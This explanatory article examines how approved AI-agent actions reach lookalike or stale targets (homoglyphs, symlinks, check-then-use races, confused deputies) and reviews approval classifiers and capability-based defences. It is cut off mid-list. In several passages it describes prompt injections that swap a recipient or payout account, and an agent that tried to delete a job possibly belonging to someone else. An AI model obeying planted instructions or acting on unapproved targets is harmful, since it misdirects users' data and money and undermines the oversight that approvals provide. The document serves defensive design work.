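# When an AI agent acts on a lookalike target: identity substitution and the binding of approvals

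## Agents, approvals and the difference between a name and its target

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a file editor, a browser, a mail client or a payment service. Many agents pause before a consequential step and wait for an approval, which is a decision by a person, a rule or another model that the step may go ahead. Approvers usually know the target of the action only by its name, and a name can refer to something they didn't expect. Identity substitution is the failure in which an approved action reaches a target that resembles the approved one but is a different file, site, person, account or package.

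### Tool calls and who approves them

Agents now do ordinary office work. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The model inside such an agent only produces output. To act, it writes a tool call, a request that names an action and its arguments, and a surrounding program carries out the request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside programs, gives an example that calls the tool "get_weather" with one argument, the location "New York". A call to send mail is structured the same way, with a recipient and an attachment among its arguments.

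A call's target is the thing it acts on. The arguments normally contain a name for the target, and another program, such as a mail server or a file system, has to find what that name currently refers to. This step, called resolution, often happens after the approval.

The Model Context Protocol standard recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that the user see the inputs before the call goes out, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. Products ask for approval in different ways. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Face ID check on each purchase that Dots make for a user. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, shows a typical prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and a choice between yes, no and yes without asking again. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala,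 Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time.

Answering every prompt is tedious, so Claude Code also accepts standing approvals, usually as an allow-list of rules that each approve every call fitting a pattern. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A user who picks "don't ask again" for a shell command creates an allow rule that also applies in later sessions in the same code repository. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of those rules cover a whole programming-language interpreter, so in practice the user has approved any command on any target before a call specifies one.

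The approver can also be another model. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each call that no rule has settled. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most Claude apps. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the counterpart for its coding agent, Codex, as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Requests that would have paused for a person go to a separate reviewer agent, and the limits on files and network access stay the same. OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent's job of finishing the task creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle.

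The two companies give their reviewers different evidence, partly because of prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 planted instructions.

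Anthropic keeps such text away from the classifier by showing it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's commentary or the tool outputs. This makes targets harder to identify. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked that job up or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool outputs and can occasionally look things up, so it has a better chance of tracing where a name came from, but it is also more exposed to whatever an attacker has written in those sources.

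### One report and two Jan Novaks

Suppose a user tells an agent to send the quarterly report to Jan Novak, meaning a colleague in finance. The mailbox holds messages from two people with that name, the colleague and a contact at a supplier. The agent searches the mailbox, finds the supplier contact's message first and drafts an email to that address. The approval screen shows "Send quarterly report to Jan Novak". The user approves, and the report goes to the supplier.

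Nobody attacked anyone here, and the text on the screen was true, but the design of email allows the confusion. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2024) sets out the standard format, in which a mailbox entry normally consists of an optional display name, which a mail program can show to the user, and an address, which is "a specific Internet identifier". Two mailboxes can have the same display name, because delivery depends only on the address. The part after the @ sign identifies where the mail goes, and the host there interprets the part before it as the name of a particular mailbox.

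Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) formally define this kind of error in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*. Let *t* be the tool the agent picks and *e* the entity it acts on, and let *t\** and *e\** be the correct ones. An entity binding failure occurs when *t* = *t\** and *e* ≠ *e\**, meaning that the agent picks the right tool but acts on the wrong target. An evaluation that checks only whether the agent chose the mail tool and filled in a valid address would score the mail to the supplier as a success.

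Identity substitution partly overlaps with the category Suresh Babu and Indukuri define. They compare the agent's choice with what the user intended, and their definition applies whether or not anyone approved the action. Identity substitution requires an approval, and depends on whether the action reached the target that the approver believed the approval covered. It includes cases where the agent chose correctly but the name later pointed to a different target.

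In the story of the report, four separate moments each fix a target.

| Moment | What fixes the target | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| What the user means | The user's own knowledge | Jan Novak in finance |
| What the approval screen shows | The words on the screen | "Jan Novak", which fits both people |
| What the check examines | The details that a rule, a program or a reviewing model compares | Whether the address is among the user's saved contacts, as both are |
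| What the action reaches | Resolution, when the mail server delivers | The supplier's mailbox |

An approval works only if all four refer to the same mailbox, not just the same string of letters. It is not enough for the last to match the first. If the agent had happened to pick the finance address, the report would have arrived safely, but the approval would have contributed nothing, because the same screen and check would also have allowed the other address. The condition applies separately to each target, including the report itself. If last quarter's version is in the same folder under a similar title, the agent may send the wrong file even when it has the right Jan.

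Kodathala and colleagues say an approval can fail in what the person sees, what the person's device signs or what the system then executes. These correspond roughly to the last three rows of the table. The first row is harder, because no program has direct access to what the user meant. The best a system can do is put enough on the screen for the user to notice a mismatch. If the agent writes that text, the user approves a description of the call and cannot compare it with the call itself. Under trusted rendering, code outside the agent's control builds the screen from the actual request. In the report example, that code would also have to show the address, and the user would have to know which address belongs to the colleague.

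### Resemblance, aliasing and change over time

Resemblance, the Jan Novak problem, occurs when a reader mistakes one name for another because the two look alike or because the screen shows only the part they share. A lookalike is a name that a reader mistakes for the intended one, such as a web domain that differs from a familiar one by a single character. Resemblance mostly causes a mismatch between what the user means and what the screen shows. A program that compares full addresses character by character will distinguish a lookalike from the intended address, provided that someone has given it the right address to compare against.

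An alias, or second name for a target, can defeat a permission check. The standard example is the symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another path. A path inside an approved project folder can lead to a private key stored elsewhere on the disk. If the check reads only the path, it can approve access to the project folder while the tool opens the key. Kodathala and colleagues cite a report of approval dialogs with this defect. Claude Code's file tools therefore check both the requested path and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does, so an alias can't widen a permission or bypass a prohibition.

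Rules about shell commands have no such protection. They match the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that they do not catch the same program when it is started in a different form. One partial remedy is canonicalization, which means rewriting equivalent forms of a name or request into one standard form before comparing them. Claude Code does this with common short names for PowerShell commands, and it strips the optional final dot from web hostnames. Canonicalization only helps with equivalences the programmer knew about, and a symbolic link's name does not show where it points.

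A name can stay the same while its target changes over time. For example, the screen may show the finance colleague's full address and the user may check it carefully, but the company has since closed that account and given the address to a new employee. The address is now a stale reference, meaning that it used to lead to the intended target but now leads to another. Comparing text cannot catch this because the text is identical at every step. The gap between checking a name and using it may last years, as with an allow-list that nobody revisits, or a fraction of a second, as when a program checks a file and then opens it. To handle the short gap, Claude Code confirms, when a tool opens an approved file, that the path still resolves to the location that the permission check approved.

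The tool standard has the same issue with handles, the short identifiers that a server gives out for things like a shopping basket. It states that "a handle is a name, not a capability", so holding one should confer no rights, and a server that identifies its callers should check their authorization on every call. A call with an expired handle should return an error. For an agent, this is better than reaching someone else's basket without warning, because the error can prompt it to check the reference again.

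### Honest mistakes and deliberate substitution

According to Anthropic, an agent might take a dangerous action because it oversteps out of eagerness to help, makes an honest mistake, follows a planted instruction, or pursues a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it does not currently see the last of these in practice. One case from its internal incident log has the same structure as the Jan Novak story. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent listed the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

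An attacker can cause the same call on purpose. Seip and colleagues study injections that leave the user's task alone and change a single value in it, such as the recipient's address. Because the replacement is also well-formed, it passes a filter that accepts only well-formed addresses. In one of their tests, a model sent a sales report to an impersonator. An outside observer may be unable to tell the mistake from the attack, because both can call the same tool with the same arguments, including the wrong address.

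One safeguard can therefore serve both. Anthropic's answer to all four causes is to block the action, and a check that compares the target with an independent expectation works regardless of why the agent chose that target. In the check built by Seip and colleagues, a component that has no access to the proposed value first works out what the value should be from trusted sources, such as the user's contact book. The check then compares the two values mechanically, so an attacker can make the comparison fail but can't use persuasion to make it pass.

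A contact book would not have protected the report, though, because both Jans are in it. For that case, Suresh Babu and Indukuri say the agent should ask before acting if more than one candidate remains plausible. Their rule is meant for ambiguity that involves no deception, but it ought to help against some impostors too, because someone who writes in under Jan Novak's display name becomes another candidate and triggers the question. The question has to include the addresses, or the user will be choosing between identical names.

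The cause still matters for estimating how well a safeguard works. An attacker can adapt to a check by trying variants until one passes, so a check that stops nine honest mistakes in ten may stop far fewer attacks.

### Hashes, signatures and what they cover

Two tools from cryptography can tie an approval to a particular call. One is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short, fixed-length string called a hash or digest. Changing a single character of the data changes the digest, and with a sound function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest.

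A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered the message since. A passkey, the credential that many phones use in place of a password, contains such a secret key.

Kodathala and colleagues combine the two. A gateway outside the agent's control puts the tool call into a standard form and computes its SHA-256 digest. It has the passkey on the user's phone sign a value that commits to the digest, and runs only the call it has stored. Without the standard form, two equivalent spellings of the same call would have different digests. The aim is to bind the approval, so that it is valid only for one exact action on one exact target.

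However, hashes and signatures both work on text. If the stored call contains only the name "Jan Novak", the signature is good evidence that the user's phone approved a mail to "Jan Novak", but which Jan Novak gets the report still depends on how the mail program resolves the name. The passkey also doesn't display what it signs. The user sees only what the approval page shows, so the signature can't establish that they knew about details the page left out.

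## Theory: how a name comes to stand for the wrong thing

Long before anyone built an AI agent, engineers working on web browsers and file systems had learned most of the ways a name can lead to the wrong target.

### Reading a domain name from the right

A domain name is a series of labels separated by dots, and control over it runs from right to left. In cs.technion.ac.il, the domain of the computer science department at the Technion, an Israeli university, il stands for Israel. The organisation that runs il reserves ac.il for academic institutions, and the university holds technion.ac.il. The university decides what goes to the left of that, and it gave cs to the department.

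Anyone who holds a domain can put any word in front of it, including the name of an unrelated company, so the leftmost labels show the least about who controls a site. But people who read English start at the left, and a narrow window may cut off the right. The label that matters is the one the customer registers. It is second from the right under com but third under ac.il, so software needs a list of such endings to find it.

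Holgers, Watson and Gribble (2006), in *Cutting through the Confusion*, call the domain name in a link the user's first and most important indication of which organisation they will deal with. Users don't always heed it. In 2002 Gabrilovich and Gontmakher, in *The Homograph Attack*, described a hoax in which a site that looked like the Bloomberg news service reported that someone was about to buy the company PairGain for about twice its market value. The link led to a numerical address with no domain name, but many readers believed the story. PairGain's shares rose 31% and then fell sharply.

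### Why different characters look alike

Computers store each character as a number, called a code point, and a font turns the number into a shape. Unicode, the standard that assigns the numbers, gives the Latin letter a the code point U+0061 and the Cyrillic letter а the code point U+0430. Most fonts draw the two identically. As Gabrilovich and Gontmakher explain, some of these pairs have a common origin and others match by coincidence. The Russian letter р, for example, looks like an English p but sounds like an r.

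None of this affected domain names while they could contain only unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher wrote when standards bodies were preparing to allow other alphabets, a change they thought clearly worthwhile for people who don't write in English. To show the danger, they registered a lookalike of microsoft.com in which c and o were Russian letters.

Characters within one alphabet can also look alike. *CWE-1007*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of flaw types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), gives the example of lowercase l and capital I, which look the same in some fonts. It also describes a server log in which two accounts both appear as "admin". One is spelled with a Cyrillic а and і, so an administrator who reads the log may attribute an intruder's actions to the genuine account. An approver who reads a recipient's name on a screen could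 make the same mistake.

The simplest defence is to forbid names that mix alphabets. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher objected that this would block useful names such as CNNenEspañol.com, though Unicode counts ñ as a Latin letter, so a present-day test for mixed scripts would accept it. They preferred a browser that highlights suspicious names. According to MITRE, Firefox and Chrome instead show a name in Punycode, an encoding in plain letters and digits that doesn't resemble a familiar name, if a label mixes scripts or if the top-level domain doesn't restrict the characters in its names.

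### The skeleton comparison

Gabrilovich and Gontmakher also suggested that a browser use a map of identical letters to look for collisions between names. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), the current edition of Unicode Technical Standard 39, turns that idea into an exact procedure. It gives characters a prototype, which is a stand-in of one or more characters with the same appearance. The prototype of œ, for instance, is o followed by e. To compute the skeleton of a string, a program does the following:

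1. Decompose the string, so that an accented letter becomes a plain letter followed by a separate accent.
2. Delete characters that normally have no visible form of their own, such as the zero-width joiner.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype. A character without a listed prototype stays as it is.
4. Decompose the result again, in case the replacements have disturbed the standard form.

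Two strings *X* and *Y* are confusable exactly when skeleton(*X*) = skeleton(*Y*). If the text contains a right-to-left script such as Hebrew, the program first puts the characters in the order a screen would show them.

One of the standard's examples pairs the word "scope" in Latin letters with a string of five Cyrillic letters that looks the same. Neither contains accents or invisible characters, so only the third step changes anything.

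| Shape | Code point in the Latin string | Code point in the Cyrillic string | Prototype in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | U+0073 | U+0455 | Latin s |
| c | U+0063 | U+0441 | Latin c |
| o | U+006F | U+043E | Latin o |
| p | U+0070 | U+0440 | Latin p |
| e | U+0065 | U+0435 | Latin e |

Both skeletons are the Latin string "scope", so the two strings are confusable. Comparing skeletons also catches another of the standard's examples, the word "paypal" with a Cyrillic а in place of each a. A ban on mixed alphabets would have caught the "paypal" example but not the "scope" pair, because every letter of the second string in that pair is Cyrillic. Comparing skeletons also catches some lookalikes among ordinary keyboard characters, since the prototype of the digit 1 is the lowercase letter l.

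The comparison needs two names, so an approval system that uses it has to keep a list of names the user trusts. A program could instead check whether a new name resembles any possible string in another alphabet, but the Unicode Consortium warns that this would flag a large number of legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. For example, the Latin word "circle" is unremarkable before .com, as is its Cyrillic lookalike before the Cyrillic ending .рф, but a browser might reasonably warn the user if the two were swapped.

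The comparison is also cruder than human eyesight. If *X* is confusable with *Y* and *Y* with *Z*, then *X* counts as confusable with *Z*, even if nobody would mix up *X* and *Z*. The Consortium accepted some false alarms because measuring how similar two characters look would require far more computation and better data. The confusability data changes between versions, so a system that stores skeletons has to recompute them after an update. paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing* counts 6,565 characters in the list and describes its coverage as the weak point because it maps characters one at a time.

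A longer list wouldn't help against a plausible name in ordinary letters, such as a company's name with an extra word or a different ending. The skeletons differ, so the program correctly finds no confusable pair. The reader is mistaken about who owns the name, and comparing letters can't settle that. The numerical address in the PairGain hoax is an extreme case, because it didn't resemble any name. The two Jan Novaks' display names do have equal skeletons, but so would the names on two messages from the same person, so the comparison can't show that they are different people.

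### How an operating system walks a path

Different strings can also lead to one target. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of mark@macchiato.com and Mark@macchiato.com. The receiving mail server determines whether these are the same mailbox, and a mail program has no way to check. A checker that treats them as different may let the second through when only the first is blocked, while one that treats them as equal may accept a stranger's address. Some programs keep lists of mail providers that ignore capitals or dots, but this works only for the providers listed.

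File paths have the same difficulty in a worse form, because a path is a set of directions. The Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* describes how the kernel, the core of the operating system, follows them. The kernel starts at the root directory if the path begins with a slash, and otherwise at the program's current working directory. It then looks up each part between the slashes in turn, in the directory it has reached. If the part is a directory, the kernel moves into it, and if it is a symbolic link, the kernel follows the path stored in the link and continues from wherever that ends. Linux follows at most 40 links for one path and then returns an error.

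Which file a path leads to depends on more than the path's text. The same relative path can lead two programs to different files if their working directories differ. On Linux, the same can happen with an absolute path, because two programs can have different root directories. An administrator can also mount a disk at a path, which makes the path lead to the disk's top directory instead of whatever was there before.

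A program can't safely simplify a path as text if it contains "..", the segment that stands for the parent directory. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) discusses the path "a/../b". Read as text, it means "go into a, come back out, open b", which should be the same as "b". Windows treats it that way and opens b even if a doesn't exist. Unix systems follow each step through the file system. If a is a symbolic link to a directory elsewhere, ".." leads to that directory's parent, and the b found there is a different file. A checker that shortens the path before comparing it then approves a different file from the one the tool opens.

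In Neil's simplest example, a program writes settings to one user's configuration folder, but someone has made that folder a link to another user's. The settings end up in the other user's folder, although the path contains no ".." and looks normal.

Capitalization can also make a name refer to the wrong file. A case-sensitive file system allows two files whose names differ only in capitalization, while a case-insensitive one treats those names as the same. *Unsafe at Any Copy* (2022) examines the collisions that result when files move between the two kinds of system. Its main example is a flaw in the version-control program Git that could let an attacker run code when a malicious repository was copied to a case-insensitive file system. A checker can't rely on the operating system to determine whether names are case-sensitive, because ext4, a common Linux file system, now allows case sensitivity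 to vary by directory.

Comparing path strings can therefore give the wrong answer, because the same path can lead to different files and different paths can lead to the same file. Resolving every symbolic link before the comparison prevents many of these errors, but not all. A hard link, for example, is a second ordinary directory entry for the same file, so there is no link to follow and the two paths still look unrelated. A resolved path can also become outdated, because the file system may change after the program resolves it.

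### The gap between check and use

MITRE's *CWE-367* defines a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw as one in which a program checks a resource before using it, but the resource can change in between in a way that invalidates the check. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) studies the best-known case, in Unix programs that run with their owner's privileges instead of those of the person who started them. A printing program may need such privileges to write to the printer's queue, but they also let it read every file on the machine. It therefore has to check whether the user is allowed to read the file they asked to print.

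Since 1979, Unix has had a call named access that checks whether a user has permission to use a file. The program passes a path to access and, if the check succeeds, passes the same path to a second call, open. Each call looks up the path separately, so an attacker who changes a link between the two calls can get permission for a harmless file and have the program print a secret one. Programmers had long known about this problem informally, and Dean and Hu cite a 1993 security advisory about a real instance.

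They also asked whether a clever program could avoid the problem by checking several times, and proved that it can't. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The program can find out whether the user may access a file only from the file's path, and not from a file that is already open.
- No call that checks permission also returns, in the same indivisible step, a handle or other unchangeable identifier for the file.
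- The attacker can win every race, which means changing what the path leads to at any chosen point between the program's calls.

The proof is short. Write *a* for a call that checks permission and *o* for any other call, so that a cautious program that checks and opens twice is the string *a o a o*. Write *g* for the attacker's step of putting a permitted ("good") file at the path, and *b* for putting a forbidden ("bad") one there. The attacker places a *g* just before each *a* and a *b* just after it:

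*g a b o g a b o*

Every check now reaches the permitted file, and all other calls reach the same forbidden file, so the program can't detect the switch by comparing the files it has opened. The pattern works for any number of checks in any order.

The theorem rules out only programs that go on checking names. It doesn't apply to a program that gives up its extra privileges before it opens the file, an approach Dean and Hu set aside as slow and hard to make work across Unix versions. It also doesn't apply if the operating system offers a way to check and open a file in one step. Dean and Hu extend the argument beyond files to any situation in which nobody can check a thing and take hold of it in a single step, provided that the attacker can win the races.

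An approval prompt usually fits that description, since the user looks at a name and a tool resolves it afterwards. The assumption that an attacker always wins is more realistic here than for two calls a few microseconds apart, because the user may take ten seconds to answer a prompt or may have written the allow rule last year. A later benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, tests agents for this gap. The theorem also bears on Claude Code's check that an approved path still leads to the approved location. The check closes the gap if it examines the file that the tool has already opened. If it only looks at the path again, it adds another *a* to the string and leaves the gap open.

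### A repair that failed and the interfaces that replaced it

Dean and Hu thought they could still make the attack very unlikely to succeed. In their repair, the program repeats the check and the open *k* more times and confirms that it opened the same file each time by comparing inode numbers, which the file system uses to identify files. The attacker must now show the good file to every check and the same bad file to every open, and so must switch files between each call and the next. The 2*k* + 2 calls create 2*k* + 1 races. If the attacker wins each race with probability *p* and the races are independent, the attack succeeds with a probability of about *p*^(2*k*+1).

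In tests, the attack on the unrepaired code worked once in 1.5 million attempts on a single-processor Linux machine and 117,573 times in a million on a machine with two processors. But even with *p* at one in ten, seven extra rounds reduce the attack's chance of success to 10⁻¹⁵.

A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) attacked the repair at the recommended seven rounds in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, a reply with the same main title. They succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 of 100 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. Dean and Hu's arithmetic was right, but *p* wasn't a fixed property of the machine. An attacker could push it so close to 1 for every race that its fifteenth power was also close to 1. A version that made its calls in an unpredictable order failed too. Borisov and colleagues conclude that privileged programs should never use the access call. This is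 a good reason to distrust any approval check that is safe only if an attacker is unlucky, especially if the odds were estimated from tests without a determined attacker.

The approach they found secure skips the separate check. The program starts a helper with only the user's rights, and the helper tries to open the file. If the user has no right to read it, the operating system refuses. Otherwise the helper passes back a file descriptor, a handle that stays attached to the open file whatever happens to the path. On Linux this took 135 microseconds, compared with 3 for the unsafe pair of calls. That delay is significant for a busy system program but negligible for an agent that has just waited for a person to click a button.

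Operating systems have since made the combined step easier. The Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes a call, added in Linux 5.6, that lets a program restrict how a path is resolved. For example, the program can forbid symbolic links or forbid the path from leaving a given directory. The kernel enforces these restrictions while it resolves the path, then returns either an open file or an error. If something else is changing the directories and the kernel can't verify that a ".." stayed inside the given directory, the call fails and the program may retry. Even specialists can get this wrong. FreeBSD had an earlier option of the same kind, but a bug made it effectively insecure, and version 13 replaced it with one modelled on Linux's.

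Neil describes a similar facility, os.Root, in the Go programming language. A program opens a directory once and then opens files relative to that handle, which on Unix still refers to the directory even if someone renames it. Links that stay inside the directory still work. The protection varies by platform, and a Go program running on Node.js still has the race because Node.js lacks the necessary calls. On Unix, os.Root also lets a path cross into a mounted file system, since only an administrator could have set up the mount.

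These interfaces guarantee that a file is inside a certain directory, but not that it is the file the user approved. If someone replaces this quarter's report with last quarter's under the same filename, the open call still succeeds because the replacement is also inside the project folder.

### Names that someone else can take over

MITRE's *Symbolic Name not Mapping to Correct Object* is the CWE class for stale references. Many names go stale when a system releases them for reuse.

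Domain registrations run for a fixed term. If the holder lets one lapse, anyone can register the name after a grace period. Once someone does, every old link, saved address and allow-list entry that contains the name refers to the new holder, who can also receive mail sent to the old addresses. Some services also let users rename an account and eventually offer the old name to others, so a reference to a code repository that includes the old account name may lead to a stranger's project.

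Process numbers are reused much faster. An operating system gives each running program a number from a limited range and reuses it after the program ends. An agent might note the number of a program that has stopped responding, wait for approval to shut it down and then shut down a different program that has since received the same number.

Acting quickly is no defence here, because someone who wants a domain can wait for its registration to expire, and with process numbers there is usually no attacker. The delay can also make an earlier misreading worse. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher pointed out that a bank customer who bookmarks a false address may use it for years, and a "don't ask again" rule can preserve a mistaken target in the same way.

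### Where these flaws sit in the CWE catalogue

Existing categories already covered all of these mechanisms when agents arrived. MITRE's entry for time-of-check flaws dates from 2006 and its entry for lookalike characters from 2017. The underlying ideas are older. For the general check-and-use problem, Dean and Hu cite a 1974 article on an IBM operating system. The table matches the main classes to cases described above.

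| Class | Title | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-451 | User Interface (UI) Misrepresentation of Critical Information | Resemblance | An approval screen that shows "Jan Novak" without the address |
| CWE-1007 | Insufficient Visual Distinction of Homoglyphs Presented to User | Resemblance | Two accounts that both appear as "admin" |
| CWE-61 | UNIX Symbolic Link (Symlink) Following | Aliasing | A configuration folder that links to another user's |
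| CWE-178 | Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity | Aliasing | The flaw in Git |
| CWE-367 | Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition | Change over time | The printing program |
| CWE-386 | Symbolic Name not Mapping to Correct Object | Change over time | An expired domain on an allow-list |
| CWE-706 | Use of Incorrectly-Resolved Name or Reference | Aliasing and change over time | A path that leads outside the project folder |

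The classes overlap. MITRE lists CWE-1007 as a special case of CWE-451, and CWE-386 as a special case of CWE-706. Time-of-check flaws often involve symbolic links because links are a convenient way to change where a path leads, but MITRE notes that each problem can occur without the other. It adds that people seldom report time-of-check flaws that don't involve links, although careful code probably contains them. An agent's targets are often web pages, accounts and shared documents, so its time-of-check flaws are likely to be of this less-studied kind.

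MITRE's *Use of Incorrectly-Resolved Name or Reference* (CWE-706) covers names that resolve to something "outside of the intended control sphere", beyond the area the program was supposed to reach. That fits a private key outside the project folder well enough, but it fits the report that went to the wrong Jan Novak poorly, because the agent had permission to write to both. A developer who tests an approval system only against CWE-706 will look for escapes from the permitted area and may overlook mix-ups inside it.

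## Theory: what counts as a stable identity

If an approval identifies its target only by a description such as "Jan Novak", another program has to resolve that description later. An approval could instead contain a stable identifier, which still refers to the same thing after names or circumstances change, or else fails to resolve. Computer scientists have worked on such identifiers for decades, partly because some programs had more authority than the people using them.

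### The confused deputy

Around 1977 Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the file of billing records. One user named that file for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

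*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler should have used the user's permissions to write the debugging output and Tymshare's to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which it was using. The paper's title became the standard term for a program that is tricked into misusing authority it holds for another purpose.

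Checking the filename would not have solved the problem. A ban on other directories would have blocked legitimate requests, and so would a ban on SYSX, which some users were allowed to access. A list of sensitive files would have gone out of date whenever someone added a new one. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy points out that the compiler's code had been correct until Tymshare gave it the extra permission. An agent's old allow rule can become unsafe in the same way when someone connects the agent to a new account.

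Agents are deputies too, since they use one party's credentials while taking names from emails and web pages that other people wrote. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists three differences from Hardy's case. An agent's choice of action is probabilistic and depends on its prompt. Its authority comes through a chain of people, companies and programs. And the malicious request arrives as text inside a document or message, whereas Tymshare's user typed a filename into a filename field.

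Software for building agents often leaves this gap open. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are authorised. In a test on a simulated merchant account, LangChain's normal code carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. The account number was well-formed, and nothing compared it with the merchant's own.

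A confused deputy differs slightly from identity substitution. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a set *R* of permitted pairs to define an agent as a confused deputy when (user, target) ∉ *R* but (agent, target) ∈ *R*. This happens when, for example, an employee without access to the salary database gets the figures through an agent that has access. The Jan Novak mix-up does not meet this condition because the user is permitted to write to both people, which is also why it fits CWE-706 poorly. Hardy's diagnosis is still useful because in both cases one mechanism determines which target the program acts on and a separate one determines whether it is allowed to.

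### One reference that names and permits

Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. In the repaired design, the compiler holds a capability to the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user who has no capability to the billing file cannot supply it as the output destination, and the compiler no longer has to resolve a filename.

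*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains why ordinary permission lists can't work this way. An access control list sits with a file and records who may use it, so a program needs some other way to refer to the file. The program therefore gets the name and the permission separately and may combine them wrongly. The paper uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. Opening a file by path on Unix works like this, because the program presents no credential and the call either succeeds or fails. Separate keys are an improvement, but a program that tries every key it has until one fits can still become a confused deputy.

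Miller and colleagues regard Unix file descriptors as close to capabilities. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, repair Hardy's compiler by having a launcher with limited authority open the debugging file and pass the open descriptor to the compiler. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues used the same technique to close the gap between check and use. It works for both problems because the program that receives the descriptor never looks up a name.

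For the quarterly report, the user could pick the finance colleague's mailbox from an address book, and trusted code could then give the agent a capability that sends only to that mailbox. If the agent later confused the two Jans, it could not write to the supplier.

This protection weakens as the agent acquires more capabilities. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines when a program is free of confused deputy attacks and proves that capabilities don't prevent all of them. Capabilities stop an attacker from naming a forbidden target, but the attacker may still influence how the deputy chooses among references it already holds. An agent with a capability to each Jan's mailbox is vulnerable in this way, since a planted sentence might persuade it to use the wrong one. The paper also identifies restrictions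 under which capabilities are sufficient, but these would make a programming language useless for almost all practical purposes.

Their alternative is to track provenance, meaning which party's data influenced each value. That is practical in a small formal language but harder with a language model, whose output may depend on anything it has read.

Long tasks increase the risk because an agent collects authority as it goes. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) builds on a rule that if a request starts with a set of privileges *C*₀, every later step may use only those privileges, even if the program carrying out that step has others. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies a similar rule when one agent hands work to another, so that the second agent's capability can be narrower than the first's but never wider. It also proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends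 can't prevent leaks to an authorised recipient whom outsiders can observe. For much the same reason, a capability for the right mailbox does not determine which file the agent attaches.

### What capabilities cost

Nobody can take a capability back from its holder. The usual solution is to hand out a reference to a forwarder that passes requests to the real object. The issuer can then withdraw access by switching the forwarder off. Miller and colleagues trace this solution to 1974. Forwarding adds a step to each use, though systems such as Hardy's KeyKOS reduced the delay by caching. An approval system could use a forwarder that switches itself off after one action.

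Secrecy is a bigger problem on the web, where a capability is often just a long random string in a link. Anyone who has a password-reset link, for example, can use it. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, guidance from the web standards body W3C, describes how such links leak through server logs, browser histories and the header that identifies the page a visitor came from. If many people share one link, revoking it cuts off all of them. An agent's transcript is another place where links can leak, because it may contain every link the agent has used. Thierry's *Bearer URIs RFC* (2026) proposes links of this kind. In an August 2026 reply, Alan Karp wrote that a task force on AI agent safety had ruled out bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, because they leak.

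The last drawback of capabilities is that they work best when a whole system uses them. Hardy warned that systems which added them to older mechanisms sometimes suffered the disadvantages of both. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no agent framework that enforces capability discipline from the user to the tool. They also note that a capability can be too broad. One that covers an entire email service permits a message to anybody, so it does no more than a display name to fix who the recipient is.

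### Zooko's triangle

An operating system can stop programs from forging capabilities, but no single system controls the names that people exchange in emails or print on invoices. In Wilcox-O'Hearn's *Names* (2001), an essay by a programmer better known as Zooko, the argument is that a naming system can have any two of the following properties but probably not all three:

- Human-readable: people can use the names directly.
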